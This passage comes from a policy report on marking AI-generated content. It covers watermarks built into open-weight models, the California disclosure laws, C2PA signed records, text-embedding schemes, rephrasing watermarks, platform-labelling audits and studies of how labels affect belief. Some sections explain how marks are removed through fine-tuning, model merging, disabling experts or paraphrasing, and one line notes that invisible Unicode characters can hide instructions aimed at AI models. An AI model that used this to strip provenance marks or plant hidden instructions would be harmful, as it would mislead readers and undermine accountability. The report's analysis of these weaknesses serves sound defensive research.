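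te Lintelo and colleagues took unusual care over false alarms. When they set the threshold using only OLMoE's own unmarked output, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flagged 4.7% of human text. They therefore set it using four kinds of unmarked text, including human writing and another model's output, which brought the rates on new samples close to 1%. One gap remained. If a user made the unmarked model always choose its most likely word, the detector flagged up to 5.5% of the results.

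An attacker who knows the method still has to find the three experts among OLMoE's 104 candidates. Switching off all 104 removes the mark but lowers accuracy on standard benchmarks by 5.3 percentage points. The mark can also spread to models trained on a marked model's text. When the researchers trained an ordinary Llama model this way, the detector flagged about 80% of its output. This helps an owner trace stolen weights, but it also means that a flagged text may come from a model that only learned from the marked one.

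### What survives

The table gives detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate model predicts the text, and higher values usually mean less natural writing. The researchers used different reference models, so perplexity can be compared only within a row.

| Method and tester | Models and text length | Detected at first | Effect on quality | Detected after changes |
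|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a green list (Xue and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 200 tokens | 83% | Perplexity up from 3.6 to 4.9 | 4-bit version: 74–83%; equal merge with the original: 12%; fine-tuning on mathematics: 8% |
| OpenMark (Xue and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 200 tokens | 92% | Perplexity up from 3.6 to 4.2 | 4-bit version: 79–91%; equal merge: 28%; fine-tuning on mathematics: 17% |
| GaussMark (te Lintelo and colleagues) | Two mixture-of-experts models, 300 tokens | 86–88% | Perplexity up 38–44% | Fine-tuning on web text: 37–39% |
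| Secret number per token (*OpenStamp*) | Llama-2-7B, 200 tokens | 99% | At OpenStamp's text quality, detection is about 87% | 4-bit version: 99%; chat answers after instruction training: 71% |
| OpenStamp (*OpenStamp*) | Llama-2-7B, 200 tokens | Nearly 100% | No measurable loss on three benchmarks | 4-bit version: 100%; chat answers after instruction training: 70% |
| Secret experts (te Lintelo and colleagues) | Eight mixture-of-experts models, 300 tokens | 88–95% | Perplexity up 12–16%; accuracy down 0.4 points | 4-bit version: 86–90%; fine-tuning on web text: 60–66% (two models) |

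Quantisation does little harm to the marks tested against it, because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour at lower precision. Merging and fine-tuning do much more damage. The merging figures are somewhat pessimistic, since they come from mixing a marked model with its unmarked original, which a careful developer would keep private. Scharff and colleagues found that detection was lower after this kind of merge than after more realistic ones in 93% of the settings they compared.

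The newer methods clearly do better than plain imitation, but the figures for OpenMark, OpenStamp and the secret experts all come from their own inventors. The GaussMark row needs particular caution because its figures come from a competitor's adaptation. GaussMark's designers built it for models without experts and found little or no loss of quality.

### The case for marking open models anyway

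In the study for the European Commission, Puccetti suggests that open-weight models could use structural marking. He notes that its signal is weaker than that of a watermark added during decoding, detection requires longer texts, and most techniques take more resources to apply. However, the mark remains when the model is run with different software. Removing it usually requires fine-tuning, and Puccetti points out that the average user may not have the hardware for that.

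The hardware requirement is a weaker barrier than it looks, because one person with enough hardware can remove the mark from a model and publish the result for everyone else. Users who want unmarked text can also download a model that never had a mark. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly point out that people can avoid the watermarks on closed models by switching to a good open one.

OpenStamp and the secret-experts method both depend on keeping the original weights private, because anyone who has both the original and marked weights can compare them and find the mark. OpenStamp's developers have published marked copies of popular open models to encourage adoption, but the unmarked originals are still available. Structural marking can therefore work only for models that haven't been released yet, and only if the developer never releases an unmarked version.

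Even then, it would mostly mark the text of people who aren't trying to avoid it. That could still be a lot of text, since many people run a model unmodified or quantised, and the mark survives in both cases. Anyone can run the weights and prompt them to write something harmful, so a detected mark is evidence of which model was used, but not of who used it. For this reason, Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a smaller problem for open models than for closed ones.

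### Licences and hosting sites

If technology can't stop people from removing a mark, the law could require them to leave it in place. The obvious places to impose this duty are a model's licence and the site that distributes the model. California has legislated for both, but only for images, video and audio.

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

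AB 853, which became law in October 2025, moved the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a generative AI system that doesn't add the disclosures the Act requires. Duties for large online platforms begin the same day, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028. Neither law requires a mark on text, so sites can still offer language models that write unmarked text.

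Extending these rules to text would be difficult. Many open-weight models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its permissions irrevocably, so a developer would need a different licence to be able to revoke them. A hosting site can't tell whether a language model is marked unless the developer gives it access to a detector. The site would also have to test every altered copy, because a volunteer who fine-tunes a marked model for German may erase the mark by accident. The volunteer couldn't easily restore it, since that would require the developer's secret key.

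Puccetti argues that regulators shouldn't respond to the problem by restricting the availability or use of open-weight models. A strict hosting rule for text would restrict them by removing many harmless adaptations whose makers never meant to hide anything. People who wanted unmarked text could still use the copies they had already downloaded.

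## The case for marking files in the application

The application writes the file that leaves the system, so it can attach a provenance mark regardless of who trained the model. For example, a design tool that runs on an open-weight model can sign the pictures it exports even if the model's weights carry no mark.

The application also has information that the model lacks. Suppose a manager asks a word processor's AI assistant to rewrite one paragraph of a colleague's eight-page report. The model may receive only that paragraph and an instruction. The word processor has the whole report, and it can record whether the manager accepted the new paragraph and what she changed in it afterwards. It can also distinguish this request from one for a translation or a whole new report, which a text watermark can't do.

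Signed metadata can record these details. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes separate codes for content that a model created from scratch, existing content that a model enhanced or corrected, composites with at least one AI-generated element, and human edits. The record can also refer to part of a file. C2PA's specification includes an example that attaches the note "AI assistant edited content" to text in a Word file, and others that mark spreadsheet cells or a rectangle in the opening seconds of a video. A new type of entry covers the model used and the degree of human oversight.

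### How an application signs a file

If the manager's word processor supports C2PA, it builds the record when it saves the report:

1. It lists what happened. The list must begin with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. Here it begins with "opened" and a reference to the colleague's version, followed by an edit with the time, the name of the software and the code for AI involvement.
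2. It computes a hash of the file, a short number that a standard formula derives from the contents. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash. The calculation skips the space that the record itself will occupy, and it may skip some ordinary metadata, such as a user name.
3. It gathers the hashes of all these entries into a summary, called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. Only someone who holds that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
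4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose public key this is. It can also add a time stamp from an independent service. Certificates expire, and the time stamp shows that the signature dates from before the expiry.
5. It embeds the record in the file or stores it separately.

A reader's software then checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on a list it trusts, such as the one C2PA maintains. It uses the public key to verify the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the entries and finally the hash of the report. If somebody has changed a sales figure without updating the record, the last hash won't match. Readers can't tell from the mismatch whether somebody altered the report or attached the wrong record to it. Under the specification, software that still displays the record must warn readers that the record is invalid and that they shouldn't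 attribute it to the signer.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this record for this file, and that nobody has changed the signed material since. C2PA (2025) states that a credential doesn't show whether its statements are true. The credential usually doesn't identify the user either. In January 2024 the coalition removed identified people from the core format and set up a trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software, so the signature on the report would identify the word processor, not the manager.

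An application that works as intended can still sign a false record of how a file was made. If a manager generates a paragraph in ChatGPT and pastes it into a report, the word processor may record a human edit, because it only has information about what happens inside it. People move text between programs all the time, so this seriously limits the claim that the application is the best source of information about a file's origin.

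A dishonest company could also sign statements it knows to be false. C2PA's conformance programme is meant to prevent this by requiring software makers to accept a legal agreement and show they meet security requirements. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) concludes that C2PA is promising but that nobody should rely on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

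In those uses, a credential mostly serves to show that something is genuine, which gives forgers a reason to fake one. Someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph can more easily delete the record, so lost records are a bigger problem for AI marking than forged ones.

The exception is someone who wants to discredit a real photograph, because running it through an AI tool could give it a genuine credential from an AI company. Anthropic says the credential on a file means that Claude processed it, and that people often use Claude to convert or proofread existing material. A reader would have to check the record's list of actions to find out what the tool did, and the list helps only if the application filled it in properly.

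### Where the record survives

C2PA works best with finished files. By 2024, it supported the common image, video and audio types, PDF, Office documents and e-books (C2PA, 2024). Version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, added support for live video.

Office documents are a harder case than photographs because people keep editing them. If a colleague corrects one typo in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the file no longer matches its hash, even if the program keeps the record. PDFs can accommodate some changes better because software can append an update without altering the original. Each update can have its own record, and the earlier records remain valid.

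Converting a file to another format, resizing a picture, taking a screenshot or uploading to a social platform can also remove the record. Text copied out of a document loses it too.

C2PA has a partial remedy for pictures, audio and video, which it calls a durable Content Credential. The application stores a copy of the signed record in an online repository and embeds an identifier in the content as an invisible watermark. After a screenshot, a reader's software can extract the identifier and fetch the record. If there is no watermark, the software can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for a match. Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

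This remedy doesn't work for the text watermarks now in use. Anthropic's mark contains no information about the conversation, so no one can use it to find the record of a particular document.

### C2PA in plain text

C2PA added plain text to its format in version 2.3. Version 2.4 offers three ways to attach a record to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* by Encypher, a company that sells text-signing services and helped write this part of the standard. In a web page, the record or a link to it goes in the header, which readers don't see. In source code, it goes in a comment. Both of these methods work while the file stays whole, but someone who copies a passage from the screen will usually leave the record behind.

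The third method makes the record part of the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. They normally select a version of the preceding character, such as the colour form of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write any record using one of these characters for each byte and add it to the end of the text. A 5,000-byte record would add 5,000 invisible characters to a 300-word paragraph that has only about 1,800 visible ones.

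The record then survives if someone copies the whole text unchanged, but it is lost if they copy only the first half. If they change a word, the hash no longer matches. If they combine two signed answers in one document, the text contains two records, which the specification lists as an error.

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, pointed out that the method also violates the Unicode standard, because it uses long strings of variation selectors and each selector has to follow a character it can modify. They accepted that the scheme was unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of letters. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the problem and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA.

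Two months later, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters, which usually appear as empty boxes. They are concerned about security, because invisible characters can hide information from users, including instructions meant for an AI model. If software makers followed the proposal, a signed paragraph would end in thousands of boxes, and most people would delete them.

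### Pairing a record with a watermark

OpenAI's images have carried a SynthID watermark alongside their C2PA metadata since May 2026. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the metadata holds richer information, while the watermark can preserve a signal when the metadata is gone.

The watermark is only a partial backup. After a screenshot, OpenAI's checking tool may still find that the image came from an OpenAI product. But the screenshot loses the details that only the application could supply, including the list of actions and any note that the image began as a real photograph.

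Since July 2026, supported audio from OpenAI has carried a SynthID watermark, but OpenAI lists no signed record for it. C2PA supports MP3 and WAV files, so the standard doesn't prevent OpenAI from adding one. The detector may miss the watermark if a clip is very short or heavily altered, and there is then no signed record to check instead. OpenAI now lets other companies run its image and audio checks through an API, so a newsroom could build them into its own software.

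Anthropic uses a text watermark and adds Content Credentials to files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to look for a credential in a file, but only approved organisations can use the text detector.

The watermark is in supported Claude text on every cloud service that offers the model, but Anthropic adds a credential only to files that Claude itself creates. If a developer uses its own software to turn Claude's text from the API into a PDF, the text has the watermark but the PDF has no credential from Anthropic.

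### Applications built on someone else's model

That developer can sign the PDF itself. C2PA also covers pictures that a model returns to an application without a record. Because the application requested the picture from a model, it can label the picture as AI-generated in its own signed record. This could close much of the gap in marking that Rijsbosch and colleagues found among image generators built on other companies' models. The developer may also have a legal duty to mark its output.

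Signing doesn't help with text that people copy from the application's window. For such text, the developer can keep a searchable log of the model's answers or add a watermark by rewording them.

A log of the application's answers works even for text that gives a watermark few word choices, such as code. If the application also stores what the user typed, it can distinguish an article the model wrote from one where it only corrected a comma, even long after the text has left the application.

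The text takes up little space. A million 300-word answers a day come to about two gigabytes, or 700 gigabytes a year. Making them searchable takes more space, because a passage may have changed since it left the application, and the search has to find similar texts as well as identical ones. One way is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A list of 1,000 numbers at ordinary precision takes about four kilobytes, roughly twice as much as the answer.

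Privacy, Puccetti's main concern about logging, is the bigger drawback, since the log would include medical questions and draft contracts. The application could store only a hash of each answer, but it would then find only exact copies. The person checking also has to send the passage to the company. With C2PA's lookup system, the reader's software can extract an identifier from a picture's watermark and send only that, but unmarked text has no identifier.

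A log can also produce false evidence. Someone could paste in a politician's speech and ask the application to repeat it, and a later search would find the speech among the AI's outputs. Storing the user's input would reveal this, but it would also mean keeping even more private material.

### Adding a watermark by rewording

An application that receives finished text from another company's model usually doesn't get the probabilities that a decoding watermark needs. Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *POSTMARK*, developed a method that works without them. It inserts particular words into the finished text, and the meaning of the text determines which words:

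1. The application computes an embedding of the whole text.
2. It compares this embedding with a secret table that assigns each word in a vocabulary to the embedding of an unrelated, randomly chosen document. The table is the key. The closest matches form a shortlist, and the application keeps the words on it that best fit the topic.
3. It asks a language model to rewrite the text so that it includes these words. In the main tests, their number was 12% of the text's word count, or 36 words for a 300-word answer.

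To check a text, the detector computes its embedding, uses it to rebuild the word list, and counts how many of those words or their close synonyms appear in the text. A paraphrase changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning, so the detector should produce a similar list.

PostMark's detector caught 99.4% of marked passages from GPT-4 at a false-positive rate of 1%. After another model reworded every sentence, it still caught 59% of encyclopedia-style passages and 65% of answers to questions. On answers from a small Llama chat model, the same rewording cut the detection rate from 86% to 19% for a green-list watermark and from 96% to 66% for PostMark.

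PostMark's rewritten versions are often longer, and Chang and colleagues found that all the relatively robust watermarks they examined, including their own, made text less factually accurate. That makes PostMark a poor choice for an application that summarises contracts. The method is also slow. The researchers had the model insert ten words at a time, so a 300-word answer needs four extra calls to a model, and the application can't show the user the final text until those calls finish.

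A more general approach is to have a second model paraphrase the text while its decoding program adds an ordinary watermark. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tested this at Meta on novels, Wikipedia articles and code in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). With ordinary sampling, Aaronson's scheme gave the best balance of quality and detectability. On English Wikipedia passages of 400 to 600 tokens, with moderately random sampling, the typical marked text had a detection score that about one in 6,500 unmarked texts would reach.

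One of the researchers' examples comes from *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge tells the ghost that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about it, which becomes "more of gristle than of flesh" in the marked version. This loses the pun, and the marked version also drops the crumb of cheese from Scrooge's list of things that might have upset his stomach. The mark is strong, at odds of about one in 59,000. The researchers judged that the passage kept its tone and content, though a novelist would probably disagree.

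When a small Llama model reworded 4,000-token excerpts in one go, it began to summarise, and its output was only 70% as long as the original. Rewording 500 tokens at a time raised this to 86% and made the mark much easier to detect. Texts in other languages lost more of their meaning than English texts for a mark of similar strength, although the measure used to compare meaning may work better in English.

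The mark failed most clearly on code. After a large Llama model reworded short Python functions, 92% still passed their tests, but the detector found the mark in none of those at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When a smaller model reworded the functions with more randomness, only 71% still worked, and the detector found the mark in 29% of those.

Few applications have a good reason to accept these losses. An application that runs its own copy of an open-weight model controls decoding and can add a watermark as the model writes. One that uses Claude already gets marked text, and one that uses a supported OpenAI model can turn the mark on. Rewording that text with a different model would weaken the original watermark. The method is mainly useful for closed models whose providers offer no mark through their API, and for text that existed before anyone decided to mark it.

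## The case for labelling on distribution platforms

People scrolling through a feed don't inspect files or run detectors, so a mark added by the model or the application tells them that a picture is AI-generated only if the platform turns it into a visible notice. More than half of American adults get at least some of their news from social media, according to a survey cited in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025).

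There are also far fewer large platforms than generators. Anyone can launch an image tool built on an open-weight model, but people who want a large audience for its pictures will probably post them on Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube. If those four platforms label well, they cover the output of thousands of applications, including ones whose developers ignore every marking rule. A platform can act on an unmarked file by asking the uploader about it or analysing it. It can also add a label months later, when a fact-checker exposes a fake.

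A platform can also consider the circumstances in which content is posted. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label to one AI-generated post because it could well deceive people about a serious issue just when they most needed accurate information. The company that ran the model couldn't have known when the file was generated that the post would matter so much.

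### Four tasks and how each one fails

A platform can preserve a mark already in uploaded content, show a label based on that mark, ask the uploader to declare AI use, or run its own classifier. Most large platforms combine several of these.

Preserving a mark matters because people download posts and share them elsewhere. Platforms often lose the signed record when they convert or resize an upload. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-generated files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and then downloaded what they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could find, probably because these tools also look for watermarks in the pixels. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

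A platform can miss a mark if it checks for a different kind from the one the generator wrote. IPTC traced many of the missing labels in early 2026 to this problem. Meta's generator declared AI origin in ordinary photo metadata, while Google's and OpenAI's put the declaration inside a C2PA record. Instagram seemed to check only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the C2PA record. Pinterest checked both, but it couldn't interpret the newer, more complex form of record that Google used. IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both places, which would take almost no extra effort.

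A platform can also read a mark correctly but put the label where viewers may miss it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of AI labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which viewers have to open. TikTok and X showed all of their labels directly.

Uploader declaration is usually a switch that the user turns on when posting. It is the only one of the four methods that uses what the uploader knows, such as whether an unmarked video began as real footage. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require a declaration for certain realistic AI content, although Instagram's rule excludes still images. X offers the switch but doesn't require its use.

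Self-declaration is weak because people who want to deceive won't declare anything, and many others don't bother. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that post AI content automatically, in which the account holders had labelled about 30% of posts and TikTok had labelled 1%. Advertisers may do worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertising by 509 brands. The study comes from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, and some of its flags may be wrong. But false alarms alone could hardly explain a disclosure rate below 0.1%.

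A classifier needs no cooperation from anyone. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 without explaining how it works, and AI labels were much more common on its posts uploaded from July onwards. Classifiers typically fail by missing AI-generated content or by labelling human work as AI-generated. On a platform with millions of daily uploads, even a low error rate puts false labels on many people's work.

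### What the audits found

In an October 2025 test, Indicator spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

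The other test was The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Its reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained a record naming OpenAI. They posted the video with default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI. One video is a very small sample, but it was an easy case because the platforms only had to read a record already in the file.

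When Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the uploads, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. The results depended partly on which device Indicator uploaded from.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested a wider range of generators in September 2026, after the European marking duties had begun to apply. They prompted ten popular tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, of which 15 carried a machine-readable signal. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both had a valid C2PA record. Across the platforms, only one of seven uploads from Kling, a Chinese generator, was labelled. Luma's two files had only a visible watermark, yet Instagram labelled one and YouTube the other, which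 suggests that both platforms now use more than metadata.

| Test | Content | Platforms | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images and videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | Eight, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from three companies' tools | Same five as in October | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn, Pinterest) |
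| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files from ten generators | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 61%: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes that other people had posted | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 33% |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% in six months is too large for the choice of generators alone to explain, and it supports the view that platforms can fix much of the problem when they try. But upload tests mostly measure how platforms treat files whose marks are intact, so the last row of the table is a better guide to what readers see.

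For that part of the study, the researchers collected 10,722 public posts, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "flood" or "trump", and examined a random 500 by hand. Among the 400 found through words linked to public risks, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images or videos. Only 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. It may also be lower than the sample suggests, because the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise. Five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI turned out to have an AI label.

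Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were more common on posts that the researchers found through words such as "aigenerated". The people who posted these were presumably not trying hard to hide their use of AI, so platform labelling seems to work best on the content least likely to deceive anyone.

None of these audits covered text. Rijsbosch and colleagues leave text detection to future work, and the declaration rules they quote from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube concern realistic pictures, video or sound. Under those rules, someone who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into a caption does not have to declare it. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, reports that YouTube extended its labels to AI-generated songs in its main app and its music service in October 2026.

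A researcher could easily audit how platforms label text by posting watermarked passages from Claude or ChatGPT and counting the labels. Today the count would probably be close to zero, because the companies that hold the watermark keys restrict access to their detectors and no large platform has announced that it checks for text watermarks.

### What labels do to belief

The case for platform labels also depends on readers using them well. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled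 group to about the 40th.

In the first experiment, a label that said only "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for one that said "manipulated". The plain AI label also had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

Every post in those experiments was misleading, so a reader who distrusted anything with a label would have looked well informed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed a harder test for 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. They paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. They labelled only the AI-generated images, except in one group that also saw some wrong labels.

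Participants in the study rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't, a small effect in the intended direction. But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement on whether the claim was true.

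Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score, on a scale where guessing earns zero, fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. For a reader with no leaning either way, that is a drop from about 59% correct answers to 58%. The difference was only just statistically significant. It also depends on the mix of posts, because the experiment used as many true claims with AI images as false ones. Relying on the label would do less harm in a feed where most realistic AI news pictures are deceptive.

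A label on some posts may also make the others look more trustworthy. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or altered images. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images carried one. Labelling a picture reduced participants' confidence that the event in it had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels raised their confidence in unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

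Some of that extra trust was deserved. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled genuine photographs and AI images separately, trust rose clearly for the photographs, but the increase for AI images was smaller and not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show whether the two increases differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 participants, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In those experiments, labels also reduced people's belief in true posts and their willingness to share them.

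The German figures allow a rough estimate of how complete labelling has to be. If each labelled fake loses 0.27 standard deviations of credibility and each unlabelled fake gains 0.057, the losses outweigh the gains once the platform labels more than about 17% of fakes. The 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues observed is above that threshold, so incomplete labelling probably does more good than harm to readers' judgement of the fakes themselves. This estimate leaves out the effects of labels on other posts, since they also make true posts less credible and false claims with real photographs more credible.

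Experiments with text suggest that labels inform readers but do little to protect them from being persuaded. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the argument.

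The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. The gap between the group that saw an AI label and the group that saw no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a random sample of British adults, also found that labelling an article didn't significantly change readers' support for the policy it discussed, although they rated the article as less accurate.

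Labels may even mislead readers of science posts. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct scientific information seem less credible. The label also made false posts seem more credible, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. Other text studies haven't shown this reversal, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

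These results weaken the argument for platform labels as a defence against misinformation more than they weaken the argument from transparency. A reader may want to know that a machine wrote an essay even if knowing this doesn't make the essay less persuasive. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 76% of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Wrongly labelled authors

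The experiments show that a false label can damage a photographer's or writer's credibility even when the work is accurate. After users complained that Meta had wrongly labelled their pictures "Made with AI", the company changed the label to "AI info", which is less likely to be false but also less informative.

Letting authors appeal is an obvious remedy for wrong labels. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Thirteen labelled AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo offered authors a way to contest a label.

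YouTube has since found a reasonable compromise. Creators can remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This protects honest creators from the system's mistakes, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels. Platforms could limit the harm by reviewing removals on posts that reach large audiences.

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, only 17% of respondents thought it worse to label a human-made image as AI-generated than to leave an AI image unlabelled, while 34% thought the opposite and 48% considered the two equally bad. Their answers concern images in general, though, and people whose own work had been falsely labelled might answer differently.

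### Messages, email and small sites

Platform labels don't reach content that people send to each other directly, such as in family group chats and fraudulent emails, where a warning might help. A service with end-to-end encryption can't read the messages it carries, and most people would object if an email provider analysed their messages for signs of AI.

For images and video, the recipient's phone could check for a signed record after decrypting the message, without reporting the result to the service. TikTok writes its label into downloaded files, so a video that someone saves and forwards could carry the label with it. A screen recording would still lose the record.

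Text is much harder to check. To detect a text watermark on the phone, the app would need the provider's secret key, which the provider can't safely share. Sending the message to the provider would protect the key but expose the message. Neither option is acceptable for private letters, so the recipient would have to decide which passages to submit.

About a third of the 40 popular platforms that Gao and colleagues studied had no explicit rules for AI-generated content, and small sites are less equipped to label it. A volunteer who runs a local forum can't build a classifier or handle appeals. The volunteer could read C2PA records, but would need permission from every company that runs a detector to check for text watermarks.

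One argument for relying on large platforms to label content is that fewer people see what is on small sites, and a fake that becomes popular usually moves to a large platform, which can then label it. This works for a false picture of a flood, but not for fake product reviews or a scam aimed at the members of one forum, which can do their damage without spreading.

### Power over speech

A platform can decide both what counts as AI-generated and how many people see it. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, describes how several platforms moved from labelling AI-generated content to demoting it in the summer of 2026. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short clips, but continued to recommend videos that users had edited with Snapchat's own AI tools. A platform that also sells AI tools has an interest in how it defines AI-generated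 content.

Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups worried that platforms could abuse their power to label content, and outsiders have few ways to detect such abuse. European law requires large platforms to report moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to identify labelling decisions in it. Of Instagram's reports on synthetic media, 99.97% concerned posts it had removed or demoted.

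Defenders of labelling can answer that a label restricts speech less than the alternatives. In the Oversight Board's case, the post didn't meet Meta's threshold for removal, but Meta could use a label to warn readers while leaving the post online. That answer is convincing only if the label has no hidden effect on distribution. Platforms could make it more convincing by stating whether a label affects recommendations and by showing, as Instagram and TikTok already do, whether the author or the platform added it.

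The danger is greater for text because platforms have so little evidence to judge it by. In July 2026 LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post because it "seems like AI slop". These reports reflect readers' impressions of style. A writer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's can't refute them with a watermark test, because a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the post.

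## The case for leaving text unmarked and certifying human work

Some critics expect compulsory watermarks to make readers wrongly suspect more writers of using AI, and a writer has no good way to disprove that suspicion. These critics would leave text unmarked at every stage and let people certify human work where origin matters.

Those who favor leaving text unmarked argue that a detected mark shows only that a model handled a text, not that the model wrote it, and that a missing mark shows nothing. Honest users' text carries the mark, they say, while people who want to deceive avoid it. As a result, they expect innocent people to face accusations.

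Few critics hold the whole position. The technology writer John Gruber comes closest, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argues in part that a watermark must make Claude pick worse words. That is true of the green list he describes, but the tournament Claude uses leaves each word's average probability unchanged. Gruber also objects that Claude marks even private replies that only the user will read. If the mark doesn't make those replies worse, this objection is more about principle than harm. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in a column for GeekWire, accepts most of the premises but has "mixed feelings" about watermarks, and thinks people should disclose AI use where appropriate.

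### What a detected mark shows

Anthropic accepts the first premise, warning on its help page that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive" and that Claude may not be the original author. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary, describes this as the difference between "processed by" and "authored by".

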